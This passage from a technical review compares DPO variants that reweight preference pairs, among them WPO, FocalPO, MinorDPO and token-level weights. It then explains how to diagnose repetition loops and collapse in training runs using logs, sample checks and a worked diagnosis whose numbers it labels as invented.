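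When a model spreads probability over several possible next tokens, even text that it generates itself gets a low probability. To correct for this, Zhou and colleagues divide each token's probability by the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens at that position. This sum is the average probability of a token sampled from the model. For tokens with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the sum is 0.46, so the adjusted values are 1.30, 0.65 and 0.22. A long response sampled from these probabilities would get a weight of about 0.89, close to the researchers' target of 1 for the model's own text.

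They trained two models on about 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs, five times with each method.

| Test | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, WPO | Llama 3 8B, DPO | Llama 3 8B, WPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 20.6% | 24.4% | 28.2% | 33.8% |
| AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | 18.6% | 23.7% | 24.0% | 31.0% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.36 | 7.37 | 8.10 | 8.14 |

This is one of the best-controlled trials, since both methods used the same beta, learning rate and data. But the added weights also change the average size of the training steps, and no run gave every pair the average weight to check whether that mattered.

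*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that WPO does not correctly compensate for training on other models' responses, but it too found that WPO consistently improved on DPO. So the weights seem to help, even if Zhou and colleagues' reason for using them is wrong.

#### The dispreferred response matters most

Zhou and colleagues also tried each half of the weight alone. Using only w(y_l) worked about as well as using both. Using only w(y_w) was worse than the full method and, in most settings, worse than plain DPO.

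This fits the squeezing effect, because w(y_l) weakens the push against responses that are already unlikely. Unlike DPO's weight, it also falls when both responses lose probability together. If both lose one nat per token, w(y_l) without the correction drops to 37% of its earlier value. But it falls slowly. A 100-token response must lose 100 nats to produce that drop, and by then the NPO weight with beta at 0.1 is almost zero.

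The other half, w(y_w), has the unwanted side effect of reducing a pair's weight when its preferred response loses probability, so training does less to restore that probability.

Zhou and colleagues report only win rates and judge scores, so it's unclear whether WPO prevents repetition. Their results also show that the source of the data can matter more than the weights. When they trained Llama 3 on a mixture of its own responses and GPT-4 Turbo's, plain DPO's length-corrected win rate rose from 28.2% to 44.2%, and WPO added only another 1.6 points. Some of the jump may come from GPT-4 Turbo's bias towards its own style, because it also labelled the new pairs and judged the benchmark.

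### Less weight on misordered pairs

Liu and colleagues want to reduce the extra weight that DPO gives to pairs the model ranks wrongly. They cite the finding in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that DPO rarely corrects these pairs. If the extra weight is mostly wasted, training might do better to concentrate on other pairs.

Write p for σ(beta × m), so that the DPO loss is −log p. FocalPO multiplies this loss by a power of p:

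FocalPO loss = −p^gamma × log p

With gamma at 0.05, the factor is close to 1 for well-ordered pairs and shrinks slowly as p falls. Since p has a slope of p × (1 − p) with respect to beta × m, the product rule gives

FocalPO weight = p^gamma × (1 − p) × (1 + gamma × log p)

DPO weights each example by 1 − p. Liu and colleagues also tested the opposite idea, multiplying the DPO loss by 1 − p to emphasize misordered pairs more.

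| p | DPO | FocalPO | Opposite version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 (margin of zero) | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

FocalPO's formula gives the most weight to pairs with a p of about 0.1, where the margin is clearly negative, although Liu and colleagues describe the weight as highest for margins near zero. A misordered pair gets less weight than a pair with a margin of zero only when its p is below about 0.001. FocalPO therefore still favours most misordered pairs, but less strongly than DPO does.

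On Mistral 7B, FocalPO raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.6% to 22.5%. On Llama 3 8B, trained on pairs of its own responses, the rate rose from 48.2% to 54.7%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, the gains were 0.7 and 1.5 points. The added factor is the main difference from DPO, so the trial isolates its effect fairly well. But the larger gain is surprising for such a small change in the weights, and Liu and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary between runs.

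The opposite version, which focuses on misordered pairs, scored below DPO, and the FocalPO paper takes this as evidence against that focus. The table suggests another explanation, because this version also cuts the weight on well-ordered pairs to about a fifth of DPO's. The model may have done worse because training on those pairs stopped too early. The two versions also differ greatly in strength, with an exponent of 1 in the opposite version and 0.05 in FocalPO.

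Gains of a few points also call for caution because the score for plain DPO varies between trials. On Mistral 7B Base, it was 20.6% in the trials of WPO and FocalPO but 15.1% in the IRPO trial, a difference larger than the improvement from WPO or FocalPO on that model. The benchmark was probably not the cause, since SimPO's scores in the same trials were almost identical, at 21.5% and 21.8%.

### Sparing responses that are already unlikely

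#### Repeated tokens with a slow-fading weight

Xie and colleagues blame DPO's failures on too much pressure against dispreferred responses. Their loss, MinorDPO, removes that pressure once a response has become less likely than it was under the reference model:

loss = −log σ(beta × (log p(y_w) − log p_ref(y_w)) − beta × max(0, log p(y_l) − log p_ref(y_l)))

When the dispreferred response falls below its starting probability, the second term becomes zero and has no gradient. The dispreferred response therefore has a weight of either one or zero. When that weight is zero, training only raises the probability of the preferred response, with a weight that shrinks as that response becomes more likely.

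To test it, they trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 chat model on pairs of very similar solutions to math problems, for more than 3,000 steps per run. The table shows the results for the plain DPO models and the margin at which DPO's weight falls to 1%.

| Beta | Margin at which the weight is 1% | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Learning rate 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 230 nats | Usable answers | Severe repetition |
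| 0.04 | 115 nats | Usable answers | Severe repetition |
| 0.1 | 46 nats | Usable answers | Usable answers |
| 0.2 | 23 nats | Usable answers | Usable answers |

The researchers did not score two of the runs because the repetition was so bad. These runs come close to the test that the mathematics suggests, which is to lower beta in stages. At the higher learning rate, DPO produced repeated tokens when its weight faded slowly and avoided severe repetition when it faded quickly. Larger initial steps can't explain this, because the smaller beta that slows the fading also makes the DPO gradient smaller at the start.

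This is some of the most direct evidence that DPO helps to prevent degenerate text by letting its own weight fade. The weight is not the only protection, since a learning rate ten times lower avoided severe repetition even with the slowest fading. Xie and colleagues suspect that the text would eventually break down at the lower rate too, but they did not train for long enough to find out.

The result seems to conflict with the Llama 2 runs in which DPO did not collapse even with beta at 0.0003. One reason may be that the math solutions in each pair are similar, since pairs that share many words are especially prone to likelihood displacement. This explanation is still a guess, because neither set of runs varied the similarity and Xie and colleagues do not report the number of repetitions.

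DPO-Positive also occasionally repeated tokens at the higher learning rate with beta at 0.02. The researchers mention no repetition with MinorDPO, which had the best math scores in most settings. But MinorDPO may have done well because it behaved much like ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred solutions. The researchers did not include a run with ordinary fine-tuning, so the trial can't show whether the model still learned anything from the dispreferred solutions.

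#### A cooling weight for image captions

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* replaces this all-or-nothing rule with a smooth one. Its cooling weight depends on how likely the dispreferred response currently is:

cooling weight = σ((log p(y_l) / number of tokens − floor) / tau)

The weight is one half when the log-probability per token equals the floor, and tau sets how gradually the weight changes. Inside the DPO loss, the method multiplies the dispreferred response's log-ratio, log p(y_l) − log p_ref(y_l), by this weight.

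Suppose the preferred response has lost 10 nats and the dispreferred one 60, with beta at 0.1. The margin is 50 nats, so DPO gives the pair a weight of only 0.007. With a cooling weight of 0.1, the second loss counts as 6 nats, which changes the margin to −4 and raises the pair's weight to 0.60. The upward push on the preferred response is 0.60, and the downward push on the dispreferred one is 0.06. The method therefore pushes the preferred response up much more strongly than DPO does, while keeping the downward push on the unlikely response small by comparison.

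The researchers tested this on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that describes images. CIDEr measures how closely the model's captions match those written by people, and MMBench is a broader test of image understanding.

| Training | CIDEr | MMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 142.6 | 89.6 |
| Constant in place of the cooling weight | 141.5 | 88.3 |
| Very unlikely dispreferred captions kept in | 137.4 | 87.4 |
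| Ordinary fine-tuning in the first stage | 138.9 | 88.4 |
| First stage only, no preference training | 140.7 | 86.7 |
| Plain DPO | 136.9 | 84.9 |

In the paper's table, replacing the cooling weight with a constant lowered the CIDEr score by only 1.1 points. Keeping the very unlikely captions lowered it by 5.2, and changing the first stage of training, which normally includes a mild penalty on bad captions, lowered it by 3.7. These results do not support the abstract's claim that the cooling weight is the main source of the gains.

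Discarding an example amounts to giving it a weight of zero. CHES filtering did this, and it made chat models refuse more unsafe requests. These results support not making unlikely responses even less likely, but suggest that a simple cutoff matters more than a smooth formula.

The researchers did not count repetitions, but they checked how sharply peaked the predictions became. After plain DPO, the most likely token often had more than 80% of the probability, compared with 50% to 60% after their method. One would expect this difference if the cooling weight reduces squeezing. But even at 80%, sampling picks a different token about one time in five, and repeating a word fifty times requires near-certainty.

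### Weights on the words within a pair

In *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2025) change the weights of individual tokens. They argue that words shared by both responses make training less effective, because training raises their probability in one response and lowers it in the other, and the two effects largely cancel.

They give each token a similarity score S between 0 and 1, based on how closely its embedding matches the nearest token in the other response. A small additional network sets two thresholds, and the weights follow from them:

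| Similarity to the other response | Token's weight |
|---|---|
| High | (1 − S)² |
| Middle | 1 |
| Low | 1 + S |

A token that the two responses share has a score near 1 and a weight near zero. The rule for low scores is odd because it gives more weight to a token with a score of 0.3 than to one with a score of 0, which is more distinctive.

On Llama 3.1 8B Base, the method raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 22.5% to 28.4% and the Arena-Hard win rate from 26% to 41%. Li and colleagues also trained a model with random token weights, a control that most of the other trials lack. Its length-corrected win rate was only 19.1%, so uneven weighting alone does not explain the gain. It did beat DPO on the uncorrected rate, 34.0% to 31.3%, which is a reason to trust the corrected figures more.

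The random control does not completely isolate the effect of the weights, because the full method also adds two other terms to the loss, one of which is a likelihood term on the preferred response. Scores fell when the researchers removed either term, so part of the improvement comes from them.

Li and colleagues say their method relieves the squeezing effect, but they use the term for nearly the opposite of what Ren described. In their example, DPO spreads probability from the most likely token to others. Their method leaves the predictions more peaked than DPO does. They did not measure repetition, so their results aren't evidence that token weights prevent it.

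### What makes a pair hard

Part of the disagreement over hard pairs comes from different meanings of "hard". For DPO and FocalPO, a hard pair has a negative margin, so whether a pair is hard depends on how the model has changed since training began. The finding about pairs that DPO rarely corrects must use another definition, because every margin is zero before training. It concerns pairs in which the model gives the dispreferred response a higher probability than the preferred one. In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, a hard example is a dispreferred response to which the model still assigns a high probability, whatever the margin.

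The same pair can be hard by one definition and easy by another. For example, in a pair of 40-token responses, the log-probability of the preferred response might fall from −60 to −90 nats during training, while that of the dispreferred response falls from −120 to −130.

| Question | Answer for this pair | Hard or easy |
|---|---|---|
| What is the margin? | −20 nats | Hard: DPO's weight is 0.88 with beta at 0.1, FocalPO's 0.71 |
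| Which response does the model find more likely? | The preferred one, by 40 nats | Easy |
| How likely is the dispreferred response? | About 4% for a typical token | Probably easy, with a low cooling weight |

In this pair, the preferred response has lost 30 nats and needs a stronger upward push. The dispreferred response is already unlikely, so pushing it further down could do harm. A weight on the whole pair scales both pushes together, which may be why weighting only the dispreferred response's contribution looks promising in several of these trials.

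The definitions also matter for the argument behind FocalPO. If the reference model favours the wrong response by 30 nats, DPO's weight with beta at 0.1 falls to 0.05 by the time the ranking flips. DPO may therefore leave such pairs uncorrected because its weight shrinks too soon, rather than because the pairs are impossible to learn. FocalPO would not help, since its weight is almost identical to DPO's at a margin of 30. SimPO and IRPO would help, because their weights do not depend on the reference model.

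FocalPO and SimPO change the weights in different ways, yet both beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 after length correction, so win rates alone do not settle the dispute. A better test would be to count how many initially misranked pairs each method corrects, and to check by hand how many of those pairs are mislabelled. Zhang and colleagues can safely trust their labels because they know the exact value of each route. Human and AI judges make mistakes, and when they mislabel a pair, the model's original ranking may be right.

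## How the failure is diagnosed in a training run

A developer can judge how close a run has come to breaking down from the training log, which tracks the probabilities of the responses in the dataset, and from samples of the model's output. Win rates cannot show how close the run is. The log takes almost no extra work, but most of its numbers can improve while the text degenerates.

### Reading the training log

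Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for an open-source training library, defines four numbers that the library logs during DPO.

| Name in the log | Meaning, averaged over the pairs |
|---|---|
| rewards/chosen | beta × (log p(y_w) − log p_ref(y_w)) |
| rewards/rejected | beta × (log p(y_l) − log p_ref(y_l)) |
| rewards/margins | The difference between these two, which is beta × m |
| rewards/accuracies | How often the preferred response has the higher reward |

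The names of these metrics can mislead. A "reward" here is only a scaled change in log-probability since training began. With beta at 0.1, a chosen reward of −5 means that the log-probability of the preferred responses has fallen by 50 nats on average. The accuracy is also relative to the reference model, so it can reach 100% while the model still gives some dispreferred responses a higher probability than the preferred ones. At the first step every reward is zero, so the two responses in each pair tie and the accuracy can start near 0% instead of 50%.

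Response length also affects these numbers, because Hugging Face's example code sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response. With beta at 0.1, a fall of 0.1 nats per token gives a reward of −1 for a 100-token response and −10 for a 1,000-token one.

Programs may also scale their logs differently. In the example log in Thinking Machines' *dpo guide*, the chosen reward is 0.0536 and the rejected reward is 0.0322. The guide defines the margin as the average difference between them, which would be about 0.0215, but the log shows 0.0021. The logged loss of 0.684 is consistent with the larger figure, because the loss could not be below 0.692 if the average margin were 0.0021. The code probably multiplied the margin by beta twice, so comparing it with a margin from another library could introduce a tenfold error.

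#### Loss, gradient size and divergence

The DPO loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69. For a single pair it also reveals the built-in weight, because the loss is −log σ(beta × m) and so

weight = 1 − exp(−loss)

A pair with a loss of 0.05 has a weight of about 0.05, so it now has almost no effect on training. The loss does not measure how likely either response now is.

The gradient for a pair can be small because the pair's weight has shrunk or because its two responses have similar gradients that largely cancel, as happens when the responses are nearly identical. Logging the average weight alongside the gradient size distinguishes these cases. The model may still be changing when the gradient is small, since AdamW and RMSprop rescale it. Sudden jumps in gradient size often indicate a learning rate that is too high or a faulty batch.

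Divergence from the reference model, the average of log p(y) − log p_ref(y) over the trained model's own samples, is the only commonly logged metric that depends on what the model writes. But it can understate a repetition loop. Suppose the trained model writes "when" 50 times with near certainty. The reference model might give the second "when" a probability of 0.001 but each later one 0.9, because the context already contains the repetition. Those 49 repeats add only about 12 nats to the divergence, while a fluent 200-token answer that differs from the reference by 0.1 nats per token adds 20.

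#### Healthy numbers and broken text

The loss, margin and accuracy do not show a fall in probability that both responses share. In the one-word-collapse experiments on driving lists, Li and colleagues found that ranking accuracy levelled off within 300 to 500 steps, while the margin grew to three or four times its value at that point. The growing margin made training look as if it was still progressing, but the models were collapsing during this period. Across the UltraFeedback runs, models with better ranking accuracy tended to produce text that was judged worse.

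Probability began to concentrate on one token at margins of 13 to 27 nats per token in OLMo 3, but not until 44 to 59 in OLMo 2. Li and colleagues conclude that developers cannot use the margin to decide when to stop training, though the shared shift in the hidden states often indicated which token would dominate before it did.

The log-probability of the preferred responses is a better warning, but it is not reliable either. The failure in Gemma 2 9B was visible only in the generated text. Almost all the saved samples cycled through forms of "crash", even though the preferred responses had become slightly more likely, by 0.6 nats per token.

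### Checks on sampled text

#### Counting repetition

The usual check measures how many n-grams, which are runs of n tokens or words, duplicate earlier ones. Researchers set very different thresholds for how much repetition counts as failure. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) and Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* study models that write long chains of reasoning. *DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) covers models that transcribe scanned pages. *One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes converting a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to read and write single bytes.

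| Researchers | A sample fails if |
|---|---|
| Pipis and colleagues | One 30-gram appears at least 20 times |
| Liquid AI | A passage repeats at least four times, over at least 60 characters |
| Cardoso and colleagues | It reaches the length limit and contains repeated n-grams |
| Zhang and colleagues | It reaches the length limit, at least 10% of its 8-grams are repeats, or it repeats whole sentences at least twice |

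A sample that repeats "when" 45 times passes the test of Pipis and colleagues because it contains only 16 overlapping 30-grams, while one that repeats it 50 times contains 21 and fails. Liquid AI's rule flags both. The higher threshold makes sense for reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens, where a model may restate the same equation several times for good reason. A repetition rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule used, and two models' rates are comparable only under the same rule.

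Repetition counts miss text that repeats a word in different forms. Li and colleagues therefore also counted samples dominated by one word stem, grouping "crash", "crashed" and "crashing" together.

| Model after training on driving lists | Failed the standard checks | Dominated by one word stem |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 11 of 12 saved samples |
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 39% |
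| Qwen2.5 14B | 80% | 79% |

Each check missed a complete failure that the other caught. The check based on word stems missed Mistral's failure because Mistral repeated a string of symbols, which has no word stem. The check for exact repetition missed Gemma's because Gemma varied its words enough to avoid repeating itself exactly. Neither check detects strings of unrelated words.

#### Length and missing end tokens

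A model normally finishes an answer with an end token. A model stuck in a loop usually never produces one and writes until the software stops it, so the share of samples that reach the length limit is a simple warning sign, though it also includes good long answers. A tight limit can miss the failure, because some models finish a readable answer before they start repeating. Samples should therefore run well past the normal length, and the developer should look for nearly empty answers as well as endless ones.

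#### Perplexity under the original model

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Computed on new samples with the starting model, it measures how improbable they are under that model, and it can expose nonsense that does not repeat. In one SimPO run that started from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model, Li and colleagues flagged none of the final samples for repetition, but the samples' average negative log-probability under the starting model was 3.86 nats per token, a perplexity of about 47. In a separate run a third as long, the average was 1.35 nats, a perplexity of about 4.

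Samples with low perplexity can still be degenerate, because ordinary language models assign very high probabilities to loops. *MIXCE* (Zhang et al.) warns against pushing a model into the region of extremely high probability where repetitive text lies. Unusually high and unusually low values are both warning signs, but an average can hide them. If half the samples are loops at 0.2 nats per token and half are nonsense at 2.8, the average is a normal-looking 1.5. The check also misses fluent text with the wrong content, such as a well-written answer to a request the model should have refused.

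#### Why temperature matters

The software divides the logits by the temperature before it computes probabilities. Suppose a model at temperature 1 has a 70% chance of starting a repeat and a 30% chance of moving on. The chance of a repeat rises to 84% at temperature 0.5 and 97% at 0.25. At temperature 0, the model always repeats because it uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) explains that greedy decoding cannot escape the loop because each repetition makes the next more likely, so the repetition continues until the sample reaches the length limit.

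Looping at temperature 0 is a sensitive test, but it needs a baseline. Pipis and colleagues found that OpenThinker3 1.5B, a small model trained on the reasoning of a larger teacher model, looped in 30% of its answers to competition mathematics problems at temperature 0, compared with 4% for its teacher. Raising the temperature removed most of the loops but didn't fix the underlying weakness, since the small model's answers were still much longer than its teacher's.

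Loops at temperature 1, like those in the DPO paper's failed summaries, are more serious than loops at lower temperatures. Running the original and trained models on the same prompts, at both a low temperature and temperature 1, shows whether training made an existing weakness slightly worse or changed the whole distribution.

### A worked diagnosis

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer trains a chat model with DPO for 600 steps, with beta at 0.1 and a constant learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶. The responses average 200 tokens, and each looping rate comes from 300 samples.

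| Invented measurement | Step 0 | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Margin in nats | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Pairs with a positive margin | 0% | 84% | 95% | 98% |
| Change in log p(y_w), in nats | 0 | −5 | −30 | −90 |
| Change in log p(y_l), in nats | 0 | −15 | −50 | −120 |
| Looping samples at temperature 0 | 3% | 5% | 24% | 71% |
| Looping samples at temperature 1 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 38% |

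The first three rows describe a successful run. The next two show likelihood displacement, which could still be harmless, but by step 400 the greedy samples contain loops. The original model rarely loops on these prompts, so the training caused the problem. Going back to the model from step 200 would fix this run, but the next one could fail the same way unless the developer finds the cause.

| Suspected cause | Check | Result that would point to it | Invented result |
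|---|---|---|---|
| Fault in the data or chat template | Compare the exact tokens used in training and generation, read 50 pairs, and run the loop detector on the preferred responses | Mismatched markers, swapped labels, missing end tokens or loops in the data | Tokens match, labels are right, 0.2% of preferred responses loop |
| Shared formatting tokens | Split the 90-nat fall by position, then retrain without these tokens in the loss | The fall is concentrated at the markers, and the loops disappear | Markers account for 4 nats, 37% of samples still loop |
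| Near-identical pairs | Sort the pairs by similarity, then retrain without the most similar fifth | Preferred responses fall mainly in that fifth, and the loops disappear | A fall of 98 nats there and 88 elsewhere, 35% still loop |
| Learning rate too high | Retrain at 10⁻⁶ for 3,000 steps | The same margin with few loops | A margin of 29 nats, 34% still loop |
| Push on dispreferred responses too strong | Retrain with the downward force multiplied by 0.3 until the margin is again 30 nats | Preferred responses stop falling, and the loops disappear | A fall of 3 nats, 1% loop |

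The developer first checks the chat template, the set of markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, because a mismatch can make a sound model look broken and finding it requires no new training. The developer can measure the similarity between preferred and rejected responses with edit distance or the CHES score of Razin and colleagues.

The run with the lower learning rate takes five times as many steps, so that its learning rates, summed over all steps, reach the same total. A shorter run at that rate would probably have looked healthy only because the model had changed little. In the full-parameter Llama 2 runs of Li and colleagues, this total predicted when the model would collapse. The threshold was about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, which is specific to their setup.

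With 300 samples, a looping rate near 38% has a standard error of almost three percentage points, so the small differences in the middle three reruns could be chance. The fall to 1% is too large to be chance.

The last row does not show which dispreferred responses cause the looping. When the developer sorts them by their probability under the original model, the log-probability of the least likely quarter has fallen by 240 nats on average, and that of the rest by 80. In a final run that leaves out that quarter and restores the downward force to full strength, 2% of samples loop. The squeezing effect predicts this pattern. The developer can drop those pairs or replace their dispreferred responses with the model's own, and should then check that the answers are better as well as less repetitive.

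In a real run, several causes may contribute, and removing any one might help a little. Changing two settings at once would save time but could leave the developer unsure which one mattered.

### What the Llama 3 developers changed

The check on formatting tokens reflects a problem Meta's developers encountered. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes answers that repeated themselves at the end or stopped abruptly. The developers linked both faults to the tokens that mark who is speaking and where a turn ends, and removed these tokens from the DPO loss for both the chosen and the rejected responses.

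They suspect that the tokens cause a conflict because they appear in both responses, so training raises and lowers their probability at once. The two changes would cancel if the preceding text were the same, but an end token follows different text in each response. A net decrease in its probability could make the model run on, and a net increase could make it stop too early. This explains both faults, but the report doesn't give failure rates with and without the change, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

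The developers also added a likelihood term with a coefficient of 0.2, to preserve formatting and keep the preferred responses from losing probability. The report doesn't specify whether this term is summed or averaged over the tokens, which greatly affects its strength. With their beta of 0.1, DPO initially pushes the preferred response up and the rejected response down with a force of 0.05 each. If the new term is summed, the upward force becomes 0.25, five times the downward force. If it is averaged, it adds only about 0.0007 for a response of 284 tokens, the average length in their preference data. DPO's force stays above that level until the margin reaches about 50 nats.

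Their choice of data also avoided two of the suspected causes in the worked example. They discarded pairs with similar responses and mostly used recent responses from their best models, which the model in training was more likely to write itself.

The learning rate was 10⁻⁵, ten times that of the DPO paper. With SimPO, the learning rate is the most important setting to tune, and 10⁻⁵ can make a model write incoherent sentences or only repeat itself, though a rate that fails in one recipe may work in another.

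### Loops as the dispreferred response

Developers have also used DPO to reduce repetition, with a model's own looping outputs as the dispreferred responses. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) reports an early case in which training on about 7,000 preference pairs reduced looping in a seven-billion-parameter model. On prompts chosen to provoke loops, at most 3.6% of the trained model's responses looped.

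The squeezing effect suggests why this can work. The model readily produces loops, so training against them lowers the probability of tokens that are already likely, rather than of a response the model would never write.

Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* describes using the method on a small reasoning model. The developers generated six answers to each prompt, one of them greedily, and a judge model chose the best as the preferred response. If any answer looped, it became the dispreferred response, whatever its score. The share of looping answers on their test prompts fell from 15.0% after fine-tuning to 4.3% after DPO. Reinforcement learning, with a penalty on repeated n-grams early in training, then reduced it to 0.4%.

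#### Text recognition

Cardoso and colleagues applied the original DPO loss to models that transcribe documents in Brazilian Portuguese. They collected transcriptions of 23,726 pages from four fine-tuned models, added the reference transcription of each page, and had a large model score them. From these they built 49,170 pairs, keeping looping transcriptions as dispreferred responses whenever possible. They then tested five models on 496 other pages. The counts below are their percentages converted into pages, and the quality score measures overlap with the correct text.

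| Model | Looping pages before DPO | Looping pages after DPO | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 80 | 20 | 0.640 | 0.654 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 16 | 7 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 8 | 5 | 0.904 | 0.906 |
| Nanonets-OCR2 3B | 8 | 1 | 0.917 | 0.921 |
| olmOCR 2 7B | 5 | 2 | 0.928 | 0.927 |

Loops became rarer in every model. The largest relative reduction, almost 88%, rests on very few pages (a fall from eight to one), so the Gemma result is stronger evidence. Quality hardly changed except in the smaller Qwen model, where it dropped. The researchers did not train a model only on pairs without loops, so the improvement might come partly from those pairs or from the additional training.

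#### When fewer loops mean worse answers

The byte-level Qwen model of Zhang and colleagues shows why a repetition rate should never be the only target. DPO on 4,460 pairs reduced the share of bad samples from 11.9% to 7.7%, but accuracy on 300 grade-school math problems fell from 97.7% to 80.7% and the average output length tripled. When the developers fine-tuned the model before DPO on its own clean answers, including the shortest correct solutions, accuracy after DPO was 92.7%.

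A third round cut bad samples to 0.2%, but in 211 of 252 answers the model wrote fewer than 60 characters of reasoning. The rule for building pairs favoured the shortest answers, so training taught the model to skip its reasoning. The developers changed the rule to match the two responses in each pair more closely in length and language. They also found that training on too little data could make repetition worse, as it did in a run on only 218 pairs.

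Log-probabilities had to be averaged over length because the looping response was longer in 99% of pairs, with a median of 4,918 bytes against 634. With plain DPO, a fall of 0.01 nats per byte in the log-probability of a looping response of median length would add 49 nats to the pair's margin. With beta at 0.1, that would reduce the pair's weight to below 1%, probably long before the model had stopped looping.

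#### Training only the token that starts the loop

Liquid AI's later method, which avoids long responses, finds the token where the first repeat begins and trains the model to prefer up to 20 plausible alternatives at that position. A penalty keeps the probabilities of all other tokens close to the reference model's. The looping rate fell from 10.2% to 1.4% in an early version of a 2.6-billion-parameter model, and from 22.9% to 1% in Qwen3.5 4B with greedy decoding.

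The developers usually stopped training early, when the alternatives were ahead of the loop-starting token in only 35% of cases. This was enough to reduce looping from 20–30% to 1–2%. Training longer raised the 35% share but tended to damage the model, often by creating new loops.
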